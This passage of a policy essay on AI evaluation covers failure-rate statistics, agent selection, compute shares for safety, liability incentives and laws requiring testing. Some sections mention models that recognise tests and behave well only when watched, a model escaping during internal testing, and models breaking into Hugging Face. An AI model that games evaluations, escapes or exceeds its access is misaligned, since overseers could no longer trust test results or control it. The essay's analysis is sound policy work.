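Trials can also differ from real use. Suppose 1% of the hospital's patients have contradictory records, the test includes none of them, and the agent makes a dangerous mistake in 5% of such cases. Its real failure rate is then at least 1 in 2,000, five times the bound, and repeating the same test would never reveal this. A sample of 30,000 real cases would include about 300 of these patients and produce about 15 failures. An average failure rate is even less informative about deliberate misuse, because attackers look for inputs that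 work. Someone who makes 10,000 independent attempts, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of success, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and a clever attacker would need fewer attempts.

A model that recognises tests causes a similar problem. If it recognises 90% of the 30,000 trials and always behaves well in those, only the other 3,000 are informative and the bound is 1 in 1,000. If it recognises all 30,000, the clean record is no evidence of how it behaves elsewhere. Nobody knows what percentage a given model recognises, so evaluators can't simply correct for it. The start-up should therefore spend money on making the trials more like real use before it buys more of them.

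### Choosing the best agent

A company that only wants to choose between agents can often manage with much less evidence. In *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, Srinivasan and Menzies (2026) studied this choice using records from the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. They listed the agents that no cheaper agent matched in accuracy, so each step up the list costs more and gives a higher score. On seven benchmarks, the data couldn't show that the more expensive agent was really better for 27 of the 35 steps.

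On 48 software problems from SWE-bench, the top agent cost \$170.78 to run, and its success rate was 14.6 percentage points higher than that of an agent that cost \$34.16. Even this gap was not statistically significant. If two equally good agents get different results on $m$ tasks, the chance that the same agent wins all of them is $2(1/2)^m$, which falls below 5% only when $m$ is at least six. With 48 tasks, the smallest gap that could be significant is therefore 6/48, or 12.5 points. The gap must be larger when each agent wins some of the tasks, or when researchers correct for hundreds of comparisons. A gap that isn't significant doesn't show that the agents are equally good. The more expensive one may well be better, and a company with a lot of bugs to fix might want to pay for more tests to find out.

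Running all 34 agent configurations on all 48 tasks would cost \$5,399.89. Srinivasan and Menzies used the recorded results to simulate several ways of spending less. The cheapest was successive halving, in which the tester spends a little on every agent, drops the lower-scoring half, spends more on the rest, and repeats. This met their target for \$353.62, or 6.6% of the full cost. Meeting the target by testing every agent on randomly chosen tasks cost \$755.98.

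The target was fairly lenient. The method had to pick, 80% of the time, an affordable agent whose score was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable agent. On one benchmark, no two agents were distinguishable, so any affordable pick counted. Even with 25% of the full budget, successive halving found the single best agent on SWE-bench only 60.5% of the time, although its picks were on average only 1.4 points behind. The 6.6% figure also depends on the tester knowing what each task will cost before running it. When costs were known, successive halving was cheapest on six of the seven benchmarks and tied on the seventh. When they weren't, it was cheapest on four.

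*Active Evaluation of General Agents* (Lanctot, Larson and colleagues, 2026) describes testing that adapts after every comparison. An algorithm chooses a task and two agents, receives their scores, updates its ranking and chooses again. The Elo system, used for chess ratings, reliably reduced errors, although a newer method did significantly better on data from Atari games. Srinivasan and Menzies also found that complicated methods often did no better than simple ones, so a company choosing an agent probably doesn't need an elaborate testing plan.

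Choosing between agents takes less evidence than showing that one is safe. A buyer only needs to know which agent is better. Testing soon shows which agents are weak, and choosing the wrong one of two similar agents does little harm. To judge safety, a hospital has to estimate how often an agent does something dangerous. If the agent made no dangerous mistakes on 48 tasks, the hospital could conclude only that it makes them on fewer than about 6% of tasks.

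Testing in stages helps the hospital reject bad agents. An agent that fails once in 1,000 trials will on average fail after about \$1,840 of testing, and the hospital can stop there. But if the agent is safe, the hospital still has to pay for all 30,000 trials, because the evidence of safety comes from the trials without failures. The hospital might find faults sooner by concentrating on difficult cases, but the results would not directly give the failure rate in ordinary use.

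### Spending a fixed share on safety

A spending share applies to a developer as a whole, and is usually a share of its computing power, or compute. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) lists two earlier proposals. In 2023, OpenAI pledged to use 20% of the compute it had secured by then to work on aligning superintelligent AI over four years. In 2024, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. For comparison, Gan reports that Anthropic's safety work used about 6% of its research compute in one week of 2026.

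A newer proposal is *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. It uses the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one scale. The post puts GPT-6 Astra at 169 points and cites an estimate of 210 for AI that outperforms top human experts. Developers would have to devote 25% of their compute to safety by 205 points and increase the share as capabilities grew.

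The 25% comes from nuclear power, where ptd says safety often makes up 20% to 30% of a plant's capital costs. To compare the dangers, ptd assumes that every five points on the index double the potential damage. The estimate starts from a 2026 hack of the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, with \$3 billion to \$6 billion of damage. Going from 169 to 205 points would multiply this by about 147, to between \$440 billion and \$880 billion, which is similar to ptd's \$700 billion figure for Chernobyl. In the post, ptd admits that the doubling assumption is inaccurate and that 25% is not enough, but defends the figure as one that companies might accept, which would set a precedent for stricter rules.

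The comparison with nuclear power is weak support for any particular number. A power company's spending on containment buildings and backup cooling doesn't show how much an AI developer would gain from its next dollar of safety work. Evaluation would also be only part of the 25%. A developer with \$1 billion of compute could spend \$250 million on safety but only \$5 million of that on evaluation, while one that spent \$50 million on safety might spend \$20 million of it on evaluation.

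A target set as a share of compute also leaves out human work, which can cost far more than the computing, as with the expert attempts in RE-Bench. A developer could meet such a target without hiring any experts.

### Where the compute would come from

If safety research gets more compute, customers or capability research must get less. Gan's model compares taking compute from each. At the start, a developer gives 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers. Over 18 months, its AI goes from automating programming to outperforming top human experts. A regulator chooses the shares that minimise the chance of a catastrophe, defined as a permanent loss of human control over AI. The regulator can reduce service to customers only by a limited amount and can delay each new capability by at most 12 months.

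The risk per month is

$$\lambda = \big[h(F) + k(F)\,\dot{F}\big]\,e^{-S}$$

where $F$ is how capable the AI is and $\dot{F}$ is how fast it improves. The term $h$ is the danger of having AI at that level for a month, and $k$ is the danger of each step up. $S$ is the safety knowledge that the developer has accumulated, which lowers both. The developer gains this knowledge at a rate proportional to

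$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{s}{0.05}}$$

where $s$ is the share of compute for safety research. Half of the original rate needs no dedicated compute, because a developer also learns by studying the models it has released. The square root means that returns diminish. Raising the share from 5% to 25% increases the rate of learning by only 62%.

With the original shares, the chance of a catastrophe is 75%. If customers give up compute worth 11.5% of the services they would have received during the 18 months, safety's share can rise to 14.8%, and the risk falls to 57.7%. If the regulator concentrates the same sacrifice in the early months, the risk falls to 51%. These numbers depend on the starting point, which Gan takes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. If the original risk is 25%, the early spending lowers it to 14%.

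Taking safety compute from capability research rather than from customers slows progress, which gives safety researchers more time before each new danger arrives. But it also makes customers wait longer for better models, and for the compute that capability research will no longer need once the AI reaches the final level. If customers could then use more than 63.5% of all compute, it is better to take the extra safety compute from them now. Below 63.5%, some of it should come from capability research too.

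The threshold falls to 43% if the value of extra service to customers declines more slowly than Gan assumes. It rises to 240% if that value declines faster, in which case capability research should always contribute. Capability research should also always contribute if it starts with more than about 64% of compute. According to Gan, at least 73% of Anthropic's compute spending in the first half of 2026 went to things other than paying customers, which suggests taking the compute from research. But that figure includes spending on free users, so research's share could be below 64%.

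Gan and ptd disagree about timing. In ptd's proposal, the share rises as models become more capable. In Gan's model, the best plan starts with more than a third of compute in safety and reduces that to 5% by the halfway point. Early spending does well there partly because Gan's main scenario assumes that safety knowledge never goes out of date. This may be reasonable for a general method of controlling AI systems, but not for evaluation results, because testing one model provides little evidence about a much stronger successor. Gan's model doesn't represent evaluation separately, so it gives no reason to stop testing halfway.

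### Whether a share shows anything

The basic objection to a spending share is that it measures effort rather than what developers learn. It would treat two developers who each spent 25% alike, even if one learned that its model deceives users and the other only ran an easy benchmark thousands of times.

A developer could also meet the target by relabelling its work. Research on making a model follow instructions, for example, makes it both safer and more useful, so a company could count the whole project as safety without changing the work. *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes a definition meant to be hard to evade in this way. Westover and Sheffield would rather count some harmless work as capability research than miss real capability research. They also treat work that uses little compute as negligible, which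 is sensible for slowing down AI but, applied to evaluations, would overlook a careful one by a few experts.

Gan's results suggest that this boundary matters a lot. In one version of the model, the regulator has to fix the shares before knowing how safety research works, and in the worst case the risk of catastrophe is 5.9 percentage points higher than it would be with full knowledge. The regulator could close this gap by learning whether safety work also speeds up capability research, but learning whether safety research is unproductive would not reduce it.

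Supporters of spending shares reply that outsiders can at least check them. *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) proposes that companies regularly report how they use their compute and that independent auditors verify the reports. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how this could work. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it and for how long. AI systems and staff would sort the jobs into categories, and the company would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. It would also describe some of the projects it counts as non-capability work, for example 30 drawn at random, with each project's chance of selection proportional to the compute it uses.

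The 3/n rule applies to this sample too. If an auditor examined 30 such projects and found none mislabelled, it could be 95% confident that less than about 10% of the compute in that category was mislabelled, provided it could recognise a mislabelled project. Dean and Larsen think their basic method is too easy to cheat, but that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all compute, the error is more than the 4% that the company in their example spends on non-capability research, but still small enough to distinguish a company that spends 25% on safety from one that spends 4%.

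A standard based on chip-hours has an advantage over one based on judging risk, because an auditor can count chip-hours with much less room for argument. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* considers a regime that lets companies advance when they have a strong case that doing so is safe. It calls a well-implemented version ideal, but warns that risk assessment is subjective, which makes the regime more vulnerable to a malicious or incompetent government.

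However, Dean and Larsen don't give evaluation its own category. They count it as part of the company's internal use of its models, along with coding agents and some training, and divide that use into capability and safety work. A developer could therefore cut its evaluations in half, use the compute for other safety work, and report the same share for safety. To notice the cut, the hospital would need the number of trials and failures and a description of the test cases.

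## Liability as a reason to test and a reason not to

Unlike a spending target, liability (a legal duty to pay for harm one has caused) changes what a developer gains or loses by testing. If the developer in the worked example had to pay for more of the \$500 million of harm, it would usually gain more by finding the flaw before release. But victims can use a developer's test results against it in court, which gives it a reason not to test.

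### Negligence and strict liability

In the United States, this duty comes mostly from tort law, which lets injured people sue for compensation. Judges in the 50 states have largely made this law themselves. A company is liable for negligence only if it failed to take reasonable care, while strict liability makes it pay for the harm it causes however careful it was. Strict liability covers activities such as keeping wild animals and storing explosives in populated areas, and courts hesitate to add to the list (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, 2024). Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), writes that negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers under existing law.

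If strict liability made the developer in the worked example pay for all the harm, its gains and losses would be the same as society's. Without a test, it would harden the model and make \$12 million, and the imperfect test would be worth \$1.92 million to it.

Under negligence, the test's value to the developer depends on what the court counts as reasonable care. Suppose running the test and hardening the model after an alarm is enough. The developer then owes nothing in the 1% of cases where the test misses a flaw. It makes \$20 million in 86.5% of cases and \$12 million in the other 13.5%, or \$18.92 million on average, so the test is worth \$6.92 million. The extra \$5 million is the expected harm from missed flaws, which the victims now bear.

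But if the court asks only whether the developer did what its competitors do, and none of them runs the test, the developer can release the model without running it and owe nothing, so liability gives it no reason to test.

American courts consider industry custom but aren't bound by it. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but the court still found a breach of duty, because a receiver cost little compared with the cargo that was lost. The same reasoning would count against a developer that skipped the imperfect test. The test costs \$500,000, and hardening after alarms costs another \$1.08 million on average, but together they prevent \$20 million of expected harm.

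Lawyers disagree about whether negligence also covers the decision to release a model. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, distinguishes how carefully people do something risky from whether they do it at all. Weil (2025), in *The Case for AI Liability*, expects courts to consider only how careful the developer was. After a road accident, he points out, courts ask whether the driver was drunk or texting, not whether the trip was worth the risk to pedestrians. If he is right, a developer that ran the usual tests would be fairly safe from lawsuits even if those tests left a large risk unexamined. He therefore favors strict liability.

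Ramakrishnan replies that negligence can cover the decision to sell something at all. He cites a 2014 Pennsylvania ruling that a drug company breaches its duty of care if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. Courts could apply the same rule to an AI model. He also found no case of an AI developer arguing in its defense that nobody could have predicted or prevented the model's behavior. The developers say they took reasonable precautions, so what they tested matters under either view.

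### Liability and crash tests

Gupta and colleagues tell the story of the car industry as a change in who pays for harm. In February 1964, Erling David Larsen was driving a 1963 Chevrolet Corvair in Michigan when a head-on collision drove the steering mechanism back into his head. He claimed that the design had made his injuries worse, not that it had caused the crash.

General Motors answered that it had "no duty whatsoever" to make a car safer in a collision, because cars are not meant for colliding. The trial court agreed and said that the legislature should set any such standards. Another appeals court had taken the same view in 1966, in a case about the frame of a different General Motors car.

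In *Larsen v. General Motors Corporation* (1968), the Eighth Circuit disagreed and sent the case back, giving Larsen the chance to prove that the steering was negligently designed. The Fourth Circuit, another federal appeals court, later cited the case as the main authority for a carmaker's duty to use reasonable care against foreseeable injuries in a crash, though not to build an accident-proof car. The judges in *Polk v. Ford Motor Company* called it a landmark.

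The ruling made crash tests more valuable to manufacturers. Under the old rule, the injuries a crash test could reveal were mainly ones General Motors would not have to pay for. After *Larsen*, the same test could save the company money in court. Crash dummies cost roughly \$100,000 to \$1 million each, according to Gupta and colleagues, but a company can spread the cost over many cars. A \$5 million testing programme for a model that sells 200,000 cars adds \$25 per car.

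Car makers also faced pressure from outside the courts. In 1966 Congress passed the National Traffic and Motor Vehicle Safety Act, which allowed a federal agency to set standards, investigate defects and require recalls. One of the first standards, number 204, limited how far the steering column could move back towards the driver in a crash test. It applied to new cars from January 1968, two months before the appeals court ruled on Larsen's steering column. Gupta and colleagues also mention customers who wanted safe cars. Safety ratings and insurers later rewarded good results.

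Since the new liability and the new standards arrived together, we can't tell from the timing how much each contributed. Each also made the other more effective. Ramakrishnan cites research by Conor Dwyer Reynolds which found that lawyers for injured drivers directly helped start recalls by investigating defects themselves. The history is good evidence that liability can raise the value of a test, but weak evidence that liability would have been enough without a regulator. The United States has no comparable regulator for AI.

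### How much of the harm the developer pays for

In the worked example, the developer bears 20% of the harm. Let $s$ be its share, which includes both compensation and other losses such as departing customers. In millions of dollars, its expected payoffs are

$$\text{release: } 20 - 25s \qquad \text{harden: } 12 \qquad \text{test first: } 18.92 - 5s$$

The first expression subtracts a 5% chance of losing $500s$. In the last, the developer hardens after an alarm and loses $500s$ only in the 1% of cases where the test misses a flaw. Releasing and hardening are equally good when $20 - 25s = 12$, which gives $s = 0.32$. The value of the test, before subtracting its price, is the payoff from testing first minus the better of the other two:

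$$20s - 1.08 \;\text{ if } s \le 0.32 \qquad\qquad 6.92 - 5s \;\text{ if } s > 0.32$$

When the share is below about 5%, the first expression is negative, so the developer would ignore the test and the test's value is zero. The last column of the table repeats the calculation for a developer that can't harden the model and can only drop it, earning nothing.

| Developer's share of the harm | Value of test if it can harden | Value of test if it can only drop the model |
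|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0 | 0 |
| 20% | \$2.92 million | \$1.3 million |
| 32% | \$5.32 million | \$3.7 million |
| 50% | \$4.42 million | \$7.3 million |
| 80% | \$2.92 million | \$13.3 million |
| 100% | \$1.92 million | \$12.3 million |

When hardening is possible, more liability leads to more testing only up to a point. A developer that bears more than 32% of the harm would harden the model even without a test. The test then mainly saves it from hardening sound models, and this saving is worth less as a missed flaw gets more expensive for the developer. A developer that bears 80% of the harm would pay no more for the test than one that bears 20%.

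A smaller share can lead to more testing but a worse outcome for society. Suppose the test cost \$3 million. A developer with a share between about 20% and 78% would buy it, while one that paid for everything would harden the model and skip the test, which is better for society by \$1.08 million. A legislature that judged a liability law by how many tests developers bought would prefer the worse outcome in this case.

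Liability gives developers a much stronger reason to test when dropping the model is the only alternative. A test that cost \$10 million would then be worth buying at any share above about 64%. Liability therefore encourages testing most where nobody knows a cheap and reliable way to make a model safe, provided that victims can collect damages.

These incentives depend on the developer's own estimate of the risk. Van der Merwe and colleagues warn that the companies most eager to release models may be those that think their models are safest, whether or not they are right. If a developer unknowingly underestimates the risk, liability does little to correct the mistake.

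### Why a developer might prefer not to know

A test result can't have negative value to a decision-maker who is free to ignore it, but with liability, other people can use the result too.

Suppose the developer already sells an earlier version of its model, which has the same flaw if the new one does. The flaw has injured people who can't prove what went wrong. If the test on the new model caught the flaw, their lawyers could obtain the record, and the developer would owe them \$80 million. At the original 20% share, the test was worth \$2.92 million. Now there is also a 4% chance that it will cost the developer \$80 million:

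$$2.92 - 0.04 \times 80 = -0.28$$

The developer would be better off refusing the test even if it were free. Society would still gain as much from it as before, because the \$80 million only moves from the developer to the victims.

Ramakrishnan argues that lawsuits over dangerous products of any kind give companies both a reason to test and a reason not to. A company can point to its tests as proof of care, but the test records can also help show that the product caused an injury and that the company knew of the danger. That knowledge exposes the company to punitive damages, which courts add to compensation when a defendant has behaved outrageously. The risk of bad publicity already gives companies a reason not to look for dangers, and liability gives them another.

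He thinks the problem is worse for AI than for chemicals or cars. Regulators can make chemical companies and carmakers test and report, which partly offsets the temptation to stay ignorant. AI developers in the United States face much less of this pressure. They also employ most of the people who understand the newest models, so if they choose not to investigate a danger, others may not be able to.

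Earlier economic theory was more optimistic. In *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk*, Shavell (1992) studied how liability affects people who can find out how dangerous their activity is before deciding how careful to be. Bajtelsmit and Thistle summarize his main results in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*. Under strict liability, such people learn as much as is best for society. Under negligence, the outcome depends on details such as whether the court considers only how careful they were or also whether they tried to learn the risk. Shavell and Louis Kaplow found in another paper that negligence can even lead people to learn too much, because those who meet the standard escape liability altogether. This happened above, where the test was worth \$6.92 million to the developer and only \$1.92 million to society.

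Bajtelsmit and Thistle assume in their model that courts work perfectly and that an accident reveals how dangerous the activity was. A test then gives victims no information they wouldn't have had anyway, so a developer can't protect itself by staying ignorant. Ramakrishnan describes cases where the truth may never come out unless the developer looks for it. The two accounts disagree more about how much a court can discover by itself than about incentives, and Ramakrishnan's assumption seems more realistic for a system as opaque as a large AI model.

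Insurance can weaken a company's incentive to test its product, even if courts work perfectly. A company that insures before it knows how dangerous its product is can pay a premium based on the average risk. If it tests first, it may find that its product is riskier than average and that its premium will be higher. A cautious company might prefer the certainty of the average premium. Insurance also covers much of the cost that liability is meant to impose on those responsible for harm. Doctors in the United States, for example, rarely pay malpractice claims out of their own pockets. But insurers can raise premiums after a claim, so some of the incentive remains.

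### Testing in the AI lawsuits

The first large group of tort suits over general-purpose AI models suggests that a record of testing can help a developer as well as hurt it. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, filed in California in August 2025, the family of a teenager who died by suicide allege that ChatGPT encouraged him. They also allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety evaluation to one week to launch GPT-4o a day before a Google model, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, overruled staff who wanted more time. OpenAI replied that it had tested the model thoroughly, including for users' mental health, and that "GPT-4o passed that testing".

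Ramakrishnan lists several other suits against OpenAI with similar allegations about hurried testing. If juries accept such arguments, a developer that skips tests will risk punitive damages too. But a developer could respond by running tests it expects to pass. Its lawyers could then show the results to a jury, even though its engineers would learn little from them.

Courts have so far said little about which tests reasonable care requires. In 2025, a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, another suit over a teenager's suicide. Character.AI and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle it and four related cases. Van der Merwe and colleagues point out that most viable tort claims settle, and that the rest can take years or even decades to reach a final judgment. By then, the developer will have replaced the model.

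Many of these early suits allege that a chatbot harmed a user in conversation. Such cases have an identifiable victim and often a transcript. They give developers a reason to test how a chatbot treats vulnerable users, but much less reason to test whether it would help someone attack a hospital.

Tort law may not cover some harms. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a model that repeatedly enters another company's database without damaging anything, which forces the company to spend a lot of money investigating and protecting itself. American tort law generally gives the company no claim for this. OpenAI's models did more than the model in this example when they broke into Hugging Face, but the example suggests that the victim of such an incident could have to pay part of the cost.

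Legislators have begun to fill some of the gaps. California has barred defendants from arguing that they aren't responsible because the AI acted autonomously, and it lets people sue over certain injuries from companion chatbots. Weil helped design a Rhode Island bill, SB 358, for cases where an AI system does something that would be a tort if a person did it. The original developer would have to pay if neither the user nor any company that modified the model intended or could have foreseen the act. The victim would not need to identify a precaution the developer had neglected.

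Most states also have not settled whether software counts as a product, which would make it subject to product liability rules. Some of those rules impose strict liability, and others resemble negligence. Even if they applied to software, they would not cover every danger, because a model that escapes during internal testing has not been sold to anyone.

In the European Union, a revised Product Liability Directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product. It applies to products that companies put on the market from December 9, 2026. An injured person has to prove a defect, the damage and the link between them, but not negligence. If the maker fails to hand over evidence that a court has ordered it to disclose, the court presumes that the product was defective. A developer that never ran a test has no results to hand over, so this rule could reward not testing. However, the court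 can also presume a defect when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely, which leaves the developer less to gain by not testing. The EU dropped a separate AI Liability Directive in early 2025, as Kierans and colleagues note.

### Making it safer to look

A court or legislature could treat the failure to test as negligence. But a victim must usually show that the missing test would have made a difference. This is easy with the original imperfect test, since it catches 80% of flaws and the developer would then have hardened the model. If the model recognizes half of the tests that would have exposed it, the test catches only 40%. The developer would then more likely than not have missed the flaw anyway, so the victim loses under the ordinary standard of proof. Developers therefore face less risk of liability for skipping tests when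 the available tests are poor.

Ramakrishnan expects courts to be more generous to victims than this. American judges often relax the proof of causation when the defendant was clearly careless. In one well-known ruling, Judge Guido Calabresi wrote that if an act is negligent because it makes a certain kind of accident more likely, and that accident happens, a jury may conclude that the act caused it. Ramakrishnan would also let a victim take a case to the jury just by showing that the model clearly malfunctioned, for example by encouraging a user to commit suicide. The developer would then have a strong reason to keep evidence of its care.

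He suggests that legislatures could go further and add extra damages when a developer harmed someone and had not taken reasonable measures to discover and disclose the risk. In the example where the test's value was –\$0.28 million, suppose the test costs \$500,000 and a developer that hadn't tested would owe an extra \$80 million. Testing would then pay if more than about one flaw in five led to a successful suit. Ramakrishnan also suggests extra damages for developers that hadn't employed independent evaluators, and personal liability for their directors after a catastrophe. This would reach people who decide on testing budgets and might otherwise leave before the company had to pay.

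Another approach is to protect developers that look for risks in good faith. van der Merwe and colleagues suggest a law under which investigating and documenting a risk would count as evidence of reasonable care. A stronger version would stop victims from using the findings at all. That would restore the test's value to \$2.92 million, but people injured by the earlier model would lose their \$80 million. A compromise could protect the developer only from punitive damages. If these made up \$50 million of the \$80 million, the test would be worth \$1.72 million and the victims would still receive \$30 million.

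Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* considers broader protection, in which a company that followed the industry's best practices would be effectively safe from lawsuits. Developers would then have a strong reason to run the required tests, but any further test would add nothing to their legal defense. In the worked example, a perfect test is still worth \$5.7 million to society after a clean result on the imperfect one, but a developer already immune because of that result would have no financial reason to pay for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues fear that such shields would freeze safety practices before anyone knows what good practice is.

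Compulsory documentation formally removes a developer's choice not to look for problems. It may also cost developers less than they fear. Kierans and colleagues cite research with judges, lawyers and insurers that found thorough records of good governance can considerably reduce a nuclear operator's liability. But nuclear operators also have inspectors, and the same paper describes how Japanese nuclear governance before the Fukushima disaster encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge beneath formal compliance. A developer that must document its tests but can choose them freely could do the same.

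Under strict liability, a victim would no longer need evidence that the developer was careless, but Ramakrishnan thinks this would solve only part of the problem. Evidence of carelessness would still lead to punitive damages, and evidence that the model caused the harm would become even more dangerous to the developer, because causation would be most of what the victim had left to prove.

### Harms that nobody can trace or pay for

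If someone uses an AI system to steal a person's bank password, the victim may never learn that AI was involved, let alone whose model it was. The developer then pays for only a small share of the harm, however strict the law is. If victims can trace half of the harm from a flaw to the developer and recover 40% of that, the share is 20%. If they can trace only a tenth, the share is 4%, and the developer wouldn't use the imperfect test even if it were free.

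Developers can influence how easy their models are to trace. A company can log what customers do with a model it runs on its own computers, but usually not with one it publishes for anyone to download. Ramakrishnan points out that liability can therefore favor publishing the model, which is the riskier kind of release. Under a negligence standard, a jury can at least ask whether the company had a good reason for releasing the model that way.

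For the largest harms, a developer's wealth limits how much it can pay. Ramakrishnan imagines a company with assets of \$5 billion and a possible catastrophe that would do \$200 billion of damage. The company can choose among three levels of safety work, which could include evaluations. The table's last two columns follow from his figures.

| Safety work | Cost | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Expected loss to developer |
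|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 2% | \$4 billion | \$100 million |
| Basic | \$10 million | 1% | \$2 billion | \$50 million |
| Advanced | \$50 million | 0.5% | \$1 billion | \$25 million |
| Comprehensive | \$200 million | 0.1% | \$200 million | \$5 million |

Comprehensive work is best for society, with its cost and the expected harm adding up to \$400 million. But the developer can't lose more than its \$5 billion. Under strict liability, its total expected cost is \$60 million with basic work, \$75 million with advanced work and \$205 million with comprehensive work, so it does only basic work.

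Ramakrishnan argues that a negligence rule would give the company a significant incentive to choose the advanced or even the comprehensive level, because more care could free it from liability. His figures support this only for the advanced level. If a court accepted that level as reasonable care, the company would pay \$50 million and owe nothing, which is better than \$60 million. The comprehensive level costs \$190 million more than basic work and can save the company at most \$50 million in expected losses, because under any liability rule the company can't lose more money than it has.

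A disaster can also make a company more reckless. A company that already expects one accident to bankrupt it has little to lose from another, and a risky new model might earn enough to save it. Companies may not make these calculations at all. According to Hyperdimensional, managers tend to disregard extreme risks because the possible costs are so large.

The United States has dealt with part of this problem for nuclear power through the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, which caps liability for an accident at the maximum insurance available to the industry. The Act is meant to get money to victims quickly, but capping what operators owe does not limit the damage from a meltdown.

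Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* compares the two on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether those who cause harm can pay for it, whether they would face a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. For AI catastrophes, the second and third favor regulation. The first would normally favor liability, since developers know their models better than any official does. But that advantage depends on developers wanting to learn about the risks, and liability can discourage this. Ramakrishnan therefore concludes that the law must require developers to investigate their models' risks before anyone gets hurt, and give independent people the power to check that they do.

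## Laws that require evaluation

A law that requires a test can get a developer to run it by making the test expensive to skip and by making rivals run it too.

Suppose the imperfect test again costs \$10 million, so that the developer would lose \$7.08 million by running it. If the law sets a fine $F$ for skipping the test, and the developer thinks it would have to pay with probability $q$, it will run the test when

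$$qF > 7.08$$

in millions of dollars. A fine of \$1 million, the most that California can impose for one violation of its frontier AI law, would be too small even if the developer were certain to pay it. The European Union can fine a developer 3% of its worldwide turnover. For a company with a turnover of \$10 billion, that is \$300 million, and a 2.4% chance of paying it would be enough.

A ban on releasing untested models gives the developer a stronger reason to test. In the example, the developer expects to make \$17.92 million with the test and nothing without it, so it would pay up to that amount for the test.

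When testing delays a launch, it matters whether rivals are delayed too. In an earlier example, the developer skipped a test because it would have cost \$3.5 million, including \$800,000 in sales lost to a competitor. If the competitor has to wait just as long, the developer keeps the \$800,000, its cost falls to \$2.7 million, and it gains by testing. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, Senator Adam Schiff (2026) calls for independent monitors inside AI companies and argues that only legislation can make every company accept them. A legal minimum could also help the firms in Tsoy's model, which would all gain if they all paid their provider for more safety but can't arrange this individually.

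Neither a fine nor a ban ensures that the test is good. If the law only requires "a test", the developer can run one that costs \$50,000 and never raises an alarm. A law can also require a good test that isn't worth its price, such as the \$10 million test when the developer can cheaply harden the model. A sensible law would let the developer take that precaution instead.

### Testing, publishing, admitting outsiders and getting approval

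A law that requires testing makes developers pay to build, run and grade evaluations. If the law only requires them to publish what they tested, they can comply for little more than the cost of writing a report, even if they tested almost nothing. Publication may still lead to more testing, because customers and journalists can see the gaps, but it also gives developers a reason to avoid tests that could produce embarrassing results.

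When a law requires a developer to give outside evaluators access, the developer has to give up engineers' time and some secrecy, and it no longer chooses every test. The evaluators' independence depends partly on who pays them. If the law requires approval before a release, the regulator decides how much testing is enough, and the delay may be the developer's largest burden.

The US government already exercises a kind of approval over model releases. In summer 2026, OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners at the government's request. The administration then cleared a broad launch, Axios reported on July 8. The Center for American Progress describes this as formalizing government approval for the public release of frontier models. More recently, a White House body called the SI Force gave frontier developers until December 31, 2026 to hire external safety auditors, as Hashim,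 Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet*.

### The laws already passed

Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes how American state bills moved away from liability and towards transparency, partly because of the controversy over SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws on safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). The table compares the California and New York laws with the EU's AI Act.

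| Law | When it applies | Duty to test | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Since August 2, 2025; fines since August 2, 2026 | Yes | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's SB 53 | Since January 1, 2026 | Only as far as the developer's own framework promises | \$1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | From January 1, 2027 | Only as far as the developer's own framework promises | \$1 million, then \$3 million for later violations |

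The EU presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the developer of such a model to evaluate it with standardised methods that reflect the state of the art, and to carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. The European Commission can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and it can order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. But the Act doesn't specify how many tests, staff or hours a developer must devote to evaluation.

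The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, is more specific. Developers can voluntarily follow it to show that they comply with the Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which contains the rules on evaluation. Under that chapter, evaluators need relevant expertise, access to versions of the model with few safeguards, and enough computing power for long and repeated runs. The Code treats at least 20 working days as a sign of adequate time for most risks and methods. METR had half that time for its outside assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1.

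Signatories also have to bring in independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they have searched and found nobody qualified. By the time they release a model, they must send the EU's AI Office a report on it, but they don't have to wait for approval.

The 20 days are the closest any of these laws comes to a fixed amount of testing, and they are only a guideline. For staff and computing power, the Code mostly just requires that they be "adequate", and a developer and the AI Office could easily disagree about what that means.

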